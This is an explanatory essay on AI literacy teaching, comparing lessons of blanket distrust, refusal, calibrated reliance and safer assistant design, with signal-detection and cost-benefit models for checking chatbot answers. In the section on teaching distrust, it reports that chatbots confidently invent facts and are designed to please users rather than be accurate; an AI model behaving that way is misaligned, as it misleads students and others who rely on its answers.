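# Teaching Students to Distrust Chatbots or to Judge When to Trust Them

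## What schools teach about trusting chatbots, and the terms needed to judge it

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and evaluate AI systems. Schools have begun to teach it since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and much of the teaching concerns assistants, the general-purpose chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Assistants answer almost any question in fluent, confident prose, but some of their answers are false, so teachers warn students about them. It is disputed whether these warnings help students tell right answers from wrong ones or only make them doubt both.

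### In the classroom

*Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes an AI training session for teachers and principals from the Charleston County school district in South Carolina in the summer of 2026. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, runs AI for Education, an organisation that helps schools write AI policies and trains their staff. She prompted an AI tool to create a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and gave dozens of other countries misspelled or meaningless names. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to any teacher who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too much.

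The map is an effective demonstration because anyone who has seen an atlas can spot its errors, but it is narrow evidence. An invented statistic in a well-written paragraph looks just like a real one. Students also can't tell from the map how often such tools fail, or at which tasks, and a newer tool may draw it correctly.

Charleston's middle and high school students take their own course. It uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to show that the reply may include made-up studies. It then advises students, "Always verify any factual information you get from GenAI" (generative AI), especially for classwork. Ray Knauer, a high school teacher who attended the summer training, plans to start discussions with examples of bias and fabrication. Knauer wants a balance that neither scares students away from AI nor encourages them to run to it.

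In 2024 Utah's board of education made Matt Winters its AI education specialist, the first full-time state post of the kind. Over the year before the report, Winters led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's public school instructors. The training starts with how AI works and uses that to explain bias, fabricated answers, ethical concerns and data privacy. Kristina Yamada, the board's digital technology specialist, would teach older students competence more than suspicion, telling them that they can use ChatGPT to write code but must be able to fix the program when it stops working.

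### What the international frameworks expect of students

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework in May 2025. They launched the final version on 18 June 2026, after consulting more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). The AILit Framework contains 19 competences for primary and secondary pupils, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

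One competence is evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. At the basic level, learners understand why they should verify the output, and practise by comparing an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught. At the intermediate level, they consult other sources. For example, a class planning a tourist's visit to their home town looks up the restaurants an AI tool recommended to see whether the information is outdated or invented. Advanced learners have to justify their decision, which may be to accept the output. They might read several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event, check them against primary or secondary sources, and argue for the one they would include in a report.

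Elsewhere in the framework, pupils decide whether a task calls for AI. In one exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to corners of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", then defend their choice to classmates who went elsewhere. In a competence on evaluating whole systems, pupils assess how well a system performs a task, using set criteria, human reviews or benchmark tests. This is the closest the framework comes to a lesson on how reliable a given system is.

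UNESCO (2024) had already issued a competency framework for students. It has 12 competencies under four headings (a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design) and three levels (understanding, applying and creating). UNESCO stresses critical judgement of AI solutions, but most of the headings cover much more than whether to believe a particular answer.

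PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, will also test media and AI literacy in 2029. The Australian Council for Educational Research will run the survey in more than 90 countries and economies, with a field trial in 2028. In *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) set out what the test should measure, in a first draft that the OECD will revise. Their wording leans towards suspicion, stating that because some AI systems fabricate information, students "must approach media messages with skepticism", question their accuracy and verify claims against reliable sources. The sample tasks are more balanced. In "To Use AI or Not?", students say in which of several situations they would use a chatbot. In another task, they decide whether there are valid reasons to question a piece of content or it is safe to accept.

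### Three lessons that pass as distrust

A school that teaches students to distrust chatbots could be teaching any of three different lessons, which are to reject what a chatbot says, to verify all of it, or not to use chatbots.

Hardly any of this material teaches students to reject chatbot answers outright. Yamada comes closest, with a suggested conversation for younger children, but its point is only that people, programs and robots can lie, not that they always do. The AILit Framework treats rejection as one possible outcome of an evaluation, alongside acceptance and revision. Teaching students to reject every answer would be odd, since they would then have no reason to ask a question. But they might still start doing so after a milder lesson, if what they remember is the laughter at the map.

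The common lesson is "always verify." The Charleston course contains it almost word for word, the PISA draft has a version of it, and the AILit Framework starts from it. A student who follows it literally practices blanket distrust, which means treating every answer from an assistant as suspect, whatever the task, the stakes or the system's record. Blanket distrust differs from rejection because the student still accepts answers that pass the check. But the lesson doesn't cover answers that a student has no time or means to check, so the student has to either accept them or throw them out.

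Schools have taught "do not use it" for longer. Many first tried to ban AI and have since moved towards supervised experiment, but the lesson is still common enough that people argue against it. Winters cautions against blanket bans and says AI literacy is much more than telling students not to use AI. Nurenberg (2026) argues in the *Education Week* article *‘Just Say No’ Didn’t Keep Teens Off Drugs* that people who hate AI have all the more reason to teach AI literacy.

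Almost everybody accepts a conditional form of this lesson. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, counts knowing when not to use AI as part of good AI literacy, and Rowe describes refusal as a choice that can be responsible and informed. That choice need not depend on accuracy. A student who drafts an essay alone to learn to write is not judging whether the assistant's facts are right.

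It is hard to establish how many students receive each lesson. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) coded 1,539 pages of official guidance from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. Nearly every document addresses administrators (97%) and teachers (94%), but only 22% address students directly. The researchers coded topics such as data privacy and academic integrity, but not whether a document would have students reject, verify or abstain. Two earlier studies they cite found that states present AI more as a risk to mitigate than as a tool to bring into classrooms, which would be consistent with any of the three lessons.

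Many students may have had no lesson at all. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 US teenagers, 70% said they used AI tools for schoolwork, but 73% said they lacked key AI literacy conversations with their teachers.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the terms for judging these lessons predate chatbots and come from research on people who work with automated machinery, such as pilots. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished the misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from its disuse, which is neglecting it when it would have helped. John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished it from reliance, which is a behaviour.

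Reliance means acting on an assistant's answer, for instance by copying a date into an essay. A student with ten minutes until the deadline may rely on an assistant he doesn't trust, while a classmate who trusts it may not use it because the teacher has forbidden it. A questionnaire that asks students how much they trust AI is therefore poor evidence of what they do with its answers.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a right one. Both are errors about particular answers, so the same student can make both in one evening's homework. Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite conflicting evidence or without looking for other evidence. For example, a student shows automation bias if their own working gives 42 but they write down the assistant's 48 without rechecking either.

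Calibrated trust, a term from Lee and See, is trust that rises and falls with a system's reliability on the task at hand. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want schools to make it an explicit goal. They argue that calibrating trust is fundamentally a learning problem, because a person needs a reasonably accurate idea of what a system can do, when it tends to succeed, and where it fails. School activities on machine learning often do little to teach this. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 such activities in which almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning (training a system on labelled examples) involved only using a finished system.

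Lee and See also used the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what a system can do. Blanket distrust might suit a system that fails at nearly everything, but it has no resolution, because it stays the same even when a system is excellent at explaining grammar and poor at finding page references.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A student with perfectly calibrated trust may know that an assistant gets about 80% of a certain kind of question right and still not know which answers are wrong. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability called discrimination. A change in discrimination is easy to confuse with a change in the acceptance threshold, which is how convincing an answer must seem before a person accepts it.

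Suppose a student reads 100 chatbot answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. The invented figures below show the student's decisions before any lesson and after each of two alternative lessons.

| | Before any lesson | After a lesson that only raised the threshold | After a lesson that improved discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 32 | 72 |
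| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 50 | 90 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.03 | 2.56 |

Both lessons cut over-reliance from 12 answers to 2. But in the middle column, the student also rejects 48 right answers, up from 8, and makes far more mistakes overall. This student rejects more of everything and has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. Both lessons would earn the same excellent mark on a test with only false answers, so any trial of such teaching has to include right answers too. The designers of the PISA tasks face the same choice when they decide how much of the content they show students should be sound.

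The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out for psychology in 1966. The measure, called d-prime, is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. Before the lesson, the student accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The z values are 1.28 and 0.25, a difference of 1.03. After the lesson in the middle column, the student accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The z values are −0.25 and −1.28, so the difference is still 1.03.

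A student finds some answers more convincing than others. Right answers are on average somewhat more convincing than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The student accepts any answer that is convincing enough to pass a threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many right and wrong answers the student accepts, but it doesn't change the distance between the curves' peaks, which is d′. A student with a d′ of zero accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

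The picture assumes that both curves have the same width, which real data only approximate. Also, z has no finite value for a share of 0% or 100%, so researchers usually apply a small correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI from human teammates, adds half to each count and one to each total. With this correction, a student who accepts none of 20 wrong answers has a share of 2.4% instead of 0%.

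Whether a high threshold is a mistake depends on how good the assistant is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a model for calculating the effect, in which a person first reaches an answer alone, then sees the assistant's, and either switches or stays. If a student would get 50 of 100 questions right alone, the assistant gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 40 questions, only the student on 10, and only the assistant on 40. With the accepting habits in the table's first column, the student keeps 4 of the 10 answers that only they had right and gains 36 of the 40 that only the assistant had right, for a total of 80 including the 40 they both had right. With the rejecting habits in the middle column, the student keeps 9 and gains 16, for a total of 65.

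If the assistant is bad and gets only 20 questions right, the accepting student scores 35 and the rejecting student 50. If it is right half the time, as the student is, the two habits tie at 57.5, and a threshold midway between them does slightly better than either. The student's d′ is the same in all these cases. Suspicion raises scores when the assistant is poor and lowers them when it is good, so whether a lesson that fixes the level of suspicion in advance helps students depends on how good their future assistants are.

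### From doubt to decision

A lesson that makes students doubt chatbots teaches only the first step in handling a false answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people handle false answers from systems such as customer-service chatbots and medical assistants, and separates steps that other studies often combine. A person first has to recognise that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking, then check it against another source or, in a student's case, perhaps by working the problem again. The check may not uncover the error. If it does, the person still has to act on the result.

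The process can fail at any step. People may suspect an answer is wrong and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. They may also reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it.

A made-up example shows how the losses add up. Suppose students doubt 80% of the wrong answers they meet, check half of those they doubt, find the error in three-quarters of their checks, and act on nine-tenths of the errors they find. They would then catch and correct 27 out of 100 wrong answers. Because they already doubt most wrong answers, teaching them to doubt every one would raise this only to about 34. If they still doubted 80% but checked every answer they doubted, they would correct 54.

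The same steps apply to right answers. A student who doubts a right answer loses only time if a proper check confirms it, but dropping the answer unchecked is under-reliance. Doubt alone only raises the acceptance threshold. To improve discrimination, the student must also check successfully or know the subject well enough to spot a flaw unaided.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two sources of doubt. One is the answer itself, when it is implausible, contradicts itself or clashes with something the reader knows. The other is knowledge about kinds of content, such as knowing that numbers and citations are more error-prone than most. The Charleston map is an extreme case of the first. A student who double-checks every reference an assistant supplies, but is more relaxed about its summary of a familiar novel, is using the second, which is the kind of knowledge calibrated trust requires.

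Researchers seldom study skepticism, verification and reliance together. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, nearly all measure reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When participants accept fewer wrong answers after a warning or a lesson, the usual data cannot show whether they checked more, checked better or simply rejected more answers overall.

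## The main views and the strongest case for each

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that chatbots state falsehoods fluently, but people disagree about who should deal with that and how. Some educators would teach students to be suspicious of every answer, while others would teach them to judge which answers to trust. A third group thinks both lessons ask too much of students, and that the makers of chatbots and the institutions that use them should be responsible instead. Many writers hold parts of more than one view.

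### Teach distrust

The case for distrust is that a reader can't tell an invented court case from a real one by the tone, grammar or confidence of a chatbot's answer. According to LEARN Quebec's *Why AI Literacy Can’t Be Left to Chance* (2026), Amanda Bickerstaff, who showed Charleston's teachers the garbled map, wants students and teachers to know that these tools predict rather than think, that they invent things confidently, and that their makers designed them to please rather than to be accurate.

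Students lack much of the subject knowledge that would help them judge a chatbot's answers. In their online course *Modern‑day oracles or bullshit machines?*, Bergstrom and West (2025) teach that ChatGPT seems more credible the less a person knows about the topic. They compare this to "Gell-Mann amnesia", the novelist Michael Crichton's name for noticing the errors in a newspaper story about one's own field and then believing the rest of the paper. Students are mostly in the position of someone reading the rest of the paper, because they ask chatbots about topics they don't yet understand, such as photosynthesis.

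Bergstrom and West take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. That indifference may explain why chatbots sound fluent even when they are wrong, but it doesn't show that their answers are unreliable, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth either and people are right to trust a good one.

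Many children seem to start out trusting AI. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI*, cite figures from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Of the 8- to 17-year-olds who read AI summaries in search results, 46% believe the summaries are always accurate. Among teenagers who use AI, 40% trust AI-generated news at least as much as articles by people. Both figures measure attitudes, which may not match how children use the answers. But no such system is always accurate, so a plain warning would at least correct that belief.

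Research on younger children is mixed. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which children aged 6 to 11 overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants, and in which older children were more likely than younger ones to trust information from machines. It also cites evidence that even very young children prefer a reliable computer to an unreliable one, and that school-age children are more skeptical of an inaccurate robot than adults are. Children apparently notice visible failures, but an invented reference is hard to detect.

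Another argument for teaching distrust is that students remember simple rules. A seven-year-old can repeat Kristina Yamada's line that a program can lie. "Trust it on grammar, less on page numbers, and think again when the model changes" is better advice, but few children would remember it at night with homework due. The argument is probably strongest for younger children, for whom Yamada meant the line. It also assumes that children will follow a rule they can recite, which is untested.

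Too much trust is also harder for a child to correct than too little. Ozturk and colleagues note that children who trust too much may hold incorrect information that they don't know to question, while those who trust too little miss tools that could support their learning. A child who wrongly doubts a chatbot's explanation of fractions can still learn from a textbook or a teacher, whereas a child who believes a wrong explanation has no reason to consult either.

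The best argument for distrust, especially on matters of health or safety, is that believing a false answer can do more harm than missing a true one. The strength of this argument depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a child can only accept or reject an answer. If one answer in three is wrong, rejecting every answer is better when believing a false one does more than twice the harm of missing a true one. If one in twenty is wrong, believing a false one has to do more than nineteen times the harm.

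Better engineering may never remove the errors entirely. The researcher Maria De-Arteaga told *Government Technology* that they may be fundamental to how the technology works, citing an OpenAI paper that concluded that "well-calibrated" language models must hallucinate. "Calibrated" here describes the model's own probabilities, not anyone's trust in it. But even if some errors are permanent, there could be few or many, and the case for distrust depends on how many.

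Other teachers care less about error rates than about the attitude toward chatbots that schools encourage. Lloyd Conway (2026), an art teacher in Lansing, Michigan, wrote to *Education Week* in support of the education writer Alfie Kohn, a critic of AI in classrooms. Conway fears that schools will tempt children to see chatbots as intelligent, friendly and trustworthy "rather than something to question."

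Dangol (2025), in *Beyond Users*, wants children to be interpreters who understand how AI reaches its outputs, collaborators who work with it, and "resistors" who question its outputs and reject them "when necessary". The last role involves less distrust than its name suggests. In one study, 21 children aged 6 to 11 watched a generative AI system attempt visual puzzles. Even those who couldn't yet read fluently quickly spotted inconsistencies in its solutions, and their surprise led them to ask how it had reached its answers. In another, teenagers in the United States and Nepal compared their own lives with language models' portrayals of adolescents, which often focused on violence, drugs and mental health crises.

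In both studies the young people could judge the output because they could check it against the puzzle itself or their own experience as teenagers. The results are encouraging evidence that they are willing to criticise a machine, but weaker evidence that they could resist a false claim about a subject they are still learning.

### Refusal on grounds beyond accuracy

Some educators would object to AI assistants even if every answer were right. Their best-known objection is about learning, and Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and 16 colleagues make it in the position paper *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025). In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest warns that students who learn through automation, without learning how and why things work, won't be able to solve problems when something breaks.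 Yamada makes much the same point about ChatGPT and computer code, but would still let students use ChatGPT.

Some evidence supports this objection. Hallitschke and colleagues cite a 30-month study of more than 26,000 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. General-purpose AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the average time per assignment from 64 minutes to 45, but monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months. False answers can hardly explain the fall, since homework scores rose, so a lesson in spotting errors would have done little for these students.

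Guest and van Rooij also object to corporate power. They compare AI companies to the tobacco industry, which paid for research and then cited it as proof that its products were healthy. Van Rooij complains that AI often enters classrooms without proper debate or consent, and both regard AI's "inevitability" as marketing. Guest adds that AI cannot produce good academic work. That is no longer true of the best systems, but the arguments about skills and funding don't depend on it. A separate Dutch letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asks universities to reconsider their direct financial relationships with AI companies.

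Exploitative labour is a prominent objection in *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), which had 1,189 signatures by late November 2025. The signatories also object to the piracy of artists' work and call generative AI corrosive to the agency of students and teachers. In their *Principles for Refusing GenAI in education* (2025), they promise not to rewrite curricula for the purposes of "scaffolding AI literacy". They thus decline to teach any lesson about assistants that requires putting one into the course, including a lesson in distrust. *The Right to Resist* (Furze, 2025) defends the letter as a statement of a personal right. The signatories don't ask their institutions for a ban or try to impose their refusal on colleagues or students.

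Writing teachers in the United States have proposed refusing generative AI as a position for their whole discipline. Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre (2024) base this position on ten premises in *Refusing Generative AI in Writing Studies*. They define refusal as the range of ways in which people "consciously and intentionally choose to refuse GenAI use", where they are able to (quoted in Hult, 2025, *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*). Their reasons include that generative AI makes language more uniform, that no technology is politically neutral, that teachers should stand with the exploited workers behind these systems, and that developing writers may learn less if they use generative AI.

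In March 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an association of college writing teachers, passed a resolution that draws on the guide. Under the resolution, students and teachers in writing classes don't have to use generative AI or even open an account. CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* also advise teachers not to police or punish students' use of AI, and advise those who use it in class to offer AI-free assignments that don't cut students off from the discussion. Accuracy comes up mainly as a matter of workload, because checking facts and citations takes up some of the time that AI supposedly saves.

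Critics of refusal reply that it leaves students alone with the tools. *The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025), an essay on university teaching, argues that educators who retreat from AI "out of fear or principle" give up their role in helping students develop a critical relationship with it. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution*, written by professors who share many of the refusers' concerns, argues that resistance alone cannot prepare anyone for a world where AI is already part of written work. Both replies have force for a teacher whose students use assistants anyway. Neither addresses the complaint about exploited workers, and measuring how well students judge chatbot answers could not resolve it.

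### Teach calibrated reliance

Advocates of calibrated reliance consider rejecting a chatbot's correct explanation of osmosis as serious a mistake as believing a false one. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania that would teach students when AI outputs are reliable and when they need verification or correction, as well as which research tasks to give to AI and which require human expertise. Ithaka S+R's *The Value of Skepticism in the Age of AI* recommends treating generative AI as a "fallible collaborator" whose work students should question before using.

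On this view, trust should follow performance. Suppose an assistant answers 70% of a class's history questions correctly one year and 95% two years later. A student who distrusts all chatbots treats it the same way in both years and gains nothing from the improvement. Blanket distrust also wouldn't help the student notice if the school switched to a cheaper, worse assistant. Bergstrom and West recognise this problem in their own instructor guide, *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, where they say they expect some of what they wrote in early 2025 to prove wrong within a year or two. They also keep a public log of changes.

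Michael Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that telling students to check every answer defeats its own purpose. Teachers hope that students will catch errors and learn to be wary, which worked while errors were frequent and crude. As models improve, the remaining errors are rare and plausible, and many are on points that a student can't easily check. Each time students check and find nothing, they trust the assistant a little more. The habit of checking also fades because it so seldom turns up an error, a process that psychologists call extinction. Rowe would teach students to distinguish claims they can check independently from those they can only trust because of their source, and to practise checking where it brings results.

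Rowe offers no data for this, and part of the argument supports the students. Someone who properly checks fifty answers and finds them all correct should trust the assistant more on that kind of question. The danger is that the checks miss errors, which makes the assistant's record look better than it is.

Haritz and colleagues at TU Dortmund University have the most detailed proposal for teaching calibration. They argue that engineers alone cannot produce calibrated trust. People will blindly accept or entirely reject a safe system they don't understand, and they will trust an unsafe system too much if someone explains it persuasively. Users who lack an accurate mental model of the system rely on prior attitudes and superficial cues.

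In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make predictions were more likely to reject it after seeing it err. Three years later they reported that letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions even slightly made them much more willing to use it. Haritz and colleagues infer that people reject an algorithm when their understanding of how it works doesn't explain its error, and that giving them some control over it helps. If they are right, Bickerstaff's map is a risky demonstration, because students who see a spectacular failure without learning its cause may give up on the tool instead of learning where it fails.

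Haritz and colleagues then argue that teaching can supply the missing model. They cite a 2022 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, in which people who received a lesson on machine learning relied on a model when it performed well and held back when its output was uncertain or flawed. They also cite a study in which AI literacy lowered trust in medical AI, a result the paper calls informed skepticism. The medical study is weaker support, because trust would also fall if people had merely raised their threshold for accepting AI output. Haritz and colleagues also report that novices tend to reject AI, moderately literate users have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much, so the aim is not simply more familiarity.

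In ICE-T, a proposed classroom framework, pupils learn how a system works by building one. A class might start by sorting animal cards by hand, draw the rules as a decision tree, and then write them as a program. The pupils first use a ready-made sorting game, then change its cards or rules, and finally make their own. Throughout, they explain why the system gives its results. If a pupil's decision tree classifies whales as fish because it checks only for fins, the pupil can see where the mistake came from.

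Few schools teach this way. In most activities on supervised learning, pupils only use a finished system, and a review of 133 activities found four that covered both the technical side of an algorithm and its effects on society. Haritz and colleagues therefore doubt that ordinary lessons about AI will lead to calibrated trust unless schools aim for it.

Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested ICE-T's effect on trust, and that much of their evidence comes from people using finished algorithms to make decisions, not from pupils building their own. Decision trees also differ from assistants. A pupil can trace every step by which a small tree misclassifies a whale, but doing so won't help them tell whether an assistant has the right date for the Treaty of Utrecht. They would need to know how often assistants get such dates right, or look it up.

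### Take the burden off students

Others would change the assistant instead of teaching the student. They reason that if fluent prose hides an error from a novice, a lesson about fluent prose won't reveal it. A tool that Ozturk and colleagues built for children illustrates their case. 115 learners aged 8 to 18 used it to design their own chatbots. One slider set how confident a chatbot sounded, from "I'm not sure, but..." to "The answer is...", and a separate bar showed how confident the model was in each reply. A student could therefore make a chatbot sound certain without making it more accurate.

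Students aged 10 to 13 chose more confident wording than those aged 14 to 18, although with only 24 and 15 students, the comparison is exploratory. Some of the younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. Ozturk and colleagues draw lessons for teaching from this, but the tool also shows that an assistant's tone is a design choice, so whoever sets it could tie it to how reliable the assistant is. Ozturk and colleagues cite earlier research in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty.

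Hallitschke and colleagues would build the protection into tools for children from the start. A tutor that draws only on a teacher's own material is less likely to make things up. They cite one for university students that answered incorrectly in 1.5% of 400 coded responses, although 16.5% of its answers went beyond the material it was meant to use. Design can also protect learning. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students, those who had practised with a standard assistant scored 17% lower in a later exam than students without AI. Those whose assistant gave hints instead of full solutions did about as well as the students without AI.

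However, children tend not to choose the safer tools. According to a Common Sense Media survey that Hallitschke and colleagues cite, more than half of the children who have a child-centred platform mostly use others, and only 4% name an educational or school platform as the one they use most. Estonia gave secondary students a learning app called ITI in January 2026, but they kept using other assistants more often and complained that ITI asked too many questions. Hallitschke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that such tools arrive after children have formed habits with general assistants that are easier to get, more useful and popular with their friends. If they are right, a safer tool protects only the students who are willing to use it, and the rest still have to judge answers for themselves.

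Institutions could instead restrict general assistants. *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* proposes halting generative AI products that affect children up to the end of high school, so that families, teachers and legislators have time to examine them. It focuses more on children's development, parental consent and privacy than on false answers. A pause would cover children regardless of what their teachers know about AI, but it would do little about use at home. Hallitschke and colleagues cite a European survey of more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16, in which 72% had used generative AI in the previous month.

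The best argument for this approach is that when a company changes its assistant, the change reaches every user at once, whereas a lesson helps only the students who receive it. But students don't control what companies do, and a company may have little commercial reason to make its product look less certain. Hallitschke and colleagues leave open what incentives would change that.

### Where the views agree

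People in every camp could accept Rebecca Winthrop's point, reported by Gecker and Bynum, that students should know when not to use AI. Bergstrom and West call their course a "when-to" and a "why-not-to" course. In one exercise, students write possible uses of language models on sticky notes and arrange them on a whiteboard from "terrible use" to "great use", then argue mostly about the ones in the middle. The refusers would put more of the notes at the terrible end. The Lehigh course reserves some research tasks for people, and Hallitschke and colleagues want tools to withhold full solutions when students are supposed to be practising.

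People who agree on this have different reasons. A student might avoid an assistant because it is often wrong about local history, because writing the essay unaided is the point of the exercise, or because of how its maker treated workers. Only the first reason weakens as assistants become more accurate. People also disagree about whether the student, the teacher or the company should decide.

### The factual questions that divide them

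Some of these disagreements are about values, and no experiment will end them. Others depend on facts that researchers can measure:

- What does checking cost? "Always verify" is sound advice only if students can afford to follow it. Rowe finds checking hard, slow and often inconclusive even on familiar subjects, and a novice would presumably find it harder.
- Which error is commoner, accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones? The case for distrust assumes that students believe too much. If many already reject good answers, more suspicion would add to their mistakes.
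- Do warnings sharpen judgment? A warning could help students pick out the wrong answers, or it could make them accept fewer answers of every kind.
- Does distrust lead students to stop using assistants? Refusers would welcome that, at least in writing classes. Advocates of calibrated reliance would count the lost help as a cost, unless the students were learning more without it.
- Can schools teach calibration? *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of how students judge AI-generated content, notes that researchers still know little about how learners actually evaluate an assistant's suggestions. If teaching turns out to make little difference, the case for changing the assistants themselves becomes much stronger.

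## When checking every answer is worth the cost

A student who follows Charleston's "always verify" rule spends time checking every answer, and most of the checks only confirm that the assistant was right. Whether the time is well spent depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how much harm a wrong answer does, how well the check works and how long it takes.

### A formula for checking

Let a right answer be worth 1 to the student, and let L be the loss from acting on a wrong one. The answer is right with probability p. If the student uses it unchecked, its average value is

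p − (1 − p)L

A check costs c, and it catches and repairs a share s of the errors. A repaired error becomes a right answer worth 1, while an error that slips through still costs L. The average value of a checked answer is therefore

p + (1 − p)[s − (1 − s)L] − c

The second expression exceeds the first by s(1 − p)(1 + L) − c, so checking pays when

c < s(1 − p)(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the chance that the check repairs an error, multiplied by the value of a repair. A repair is worth 1 + L because the student avoids the loss, L, and gains a right answer, worth 1.

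Suppose a right answer is worth ten minutes of a student's time, the assistant is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1), and a check catches every error (s = 1). Checking is then worthwhile only if it takes less than one minute, or 0.10 of the value of a right answer. Looking up a date in a textbook's index might take less than that, but finding a second independent source for it probably wouldn't.

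If a wrong answer does nineteen times as much harm (L = 19), as a wrong dose of medicine might, the limit rises to 1.0, or the full ten minutes. An unchecked answer then only breaks even, so a student who can't check it in less than ten minutes gains nothing by using it.

If the stakes are as low as in the first case and a check catches only half of the errors (s = 0.5), the limit falls to 0.05, or thirty seconds. Novices are probably the worst at checking, so "always verify" is hardest to justify for them, even though they hear that advice most often.

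Many adults already check selectively. In the interview-style study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of users said they always verify answers and 51% said it depends. One participant said they were more likely to verify when a wrong answer would matter more, when their own knowledge was less help, and when the answer seemed less logical.

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 13% said they always check and 24% said they rarely or never do. Some of those who rarely or never check explained that they use AI to be quick and that checking is "an extra step."

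Little is known about how much time routine checking takes in total. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the hidden work of using AI, notes that most research on verification concerns high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. There is some evidence that the effort required to check answers affects behaviour. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant cited sources, which make checking easier. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

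### Using an answer or working alone

A student can also ignore the assistant and work the problem out alone. If the student is right with probability q, a right answer is worth 1, and a wrong answer does harm L whoever produces it, working alone is worth q − (1 − q)L on average. If the assistant is right with probability p, using its answer unchecked is worth (p − q)(1 + L) more than working alone, so it is better only when p is greater than q. Higher stakes increase the difference between the two options but don't change which is better.

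When there is no way to check an answer, a student who gets 70% of chemistry questions right should prefer an assistant that gets 90% right, even on an important question, while a student who gets 95% right should prefer their own answer. This comparison ignores the time saved by asking, which can justify using an assistant slightly less accurate than the student when little is at stake. It also ignores what the student learns by working out the answer.

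### What the formula leaves out

Students can also learn from checking. A student who looks up a treaty's date may learn why the war ended, and will know a little more about how far to trust the assistant on dates. Both benefits are reasons to check more often than the formula alone would justify, especially in the first weeks with a new assistant.

A check can also do damage, by persuading a student to replace a right answer with a wrong one. If this happens to a share f of right answers, checking pays only when

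c < (1 + L)[s(1 − p) − fp]

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a check corrects half of its errors but overturns 3% of its right answers. Per 100 answers, the check corrects 2.5 and spoils 2.85, so checking every answer lowers accuracy even if it takes no time. As assistants improve, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

The value of s depends on whether the check is prone to the same mistakes as the assistant, although the formula treats s as a fixed property of the check. If the assistant took a false claim from a popular website, a search that leads back to that site will confirm the claim.

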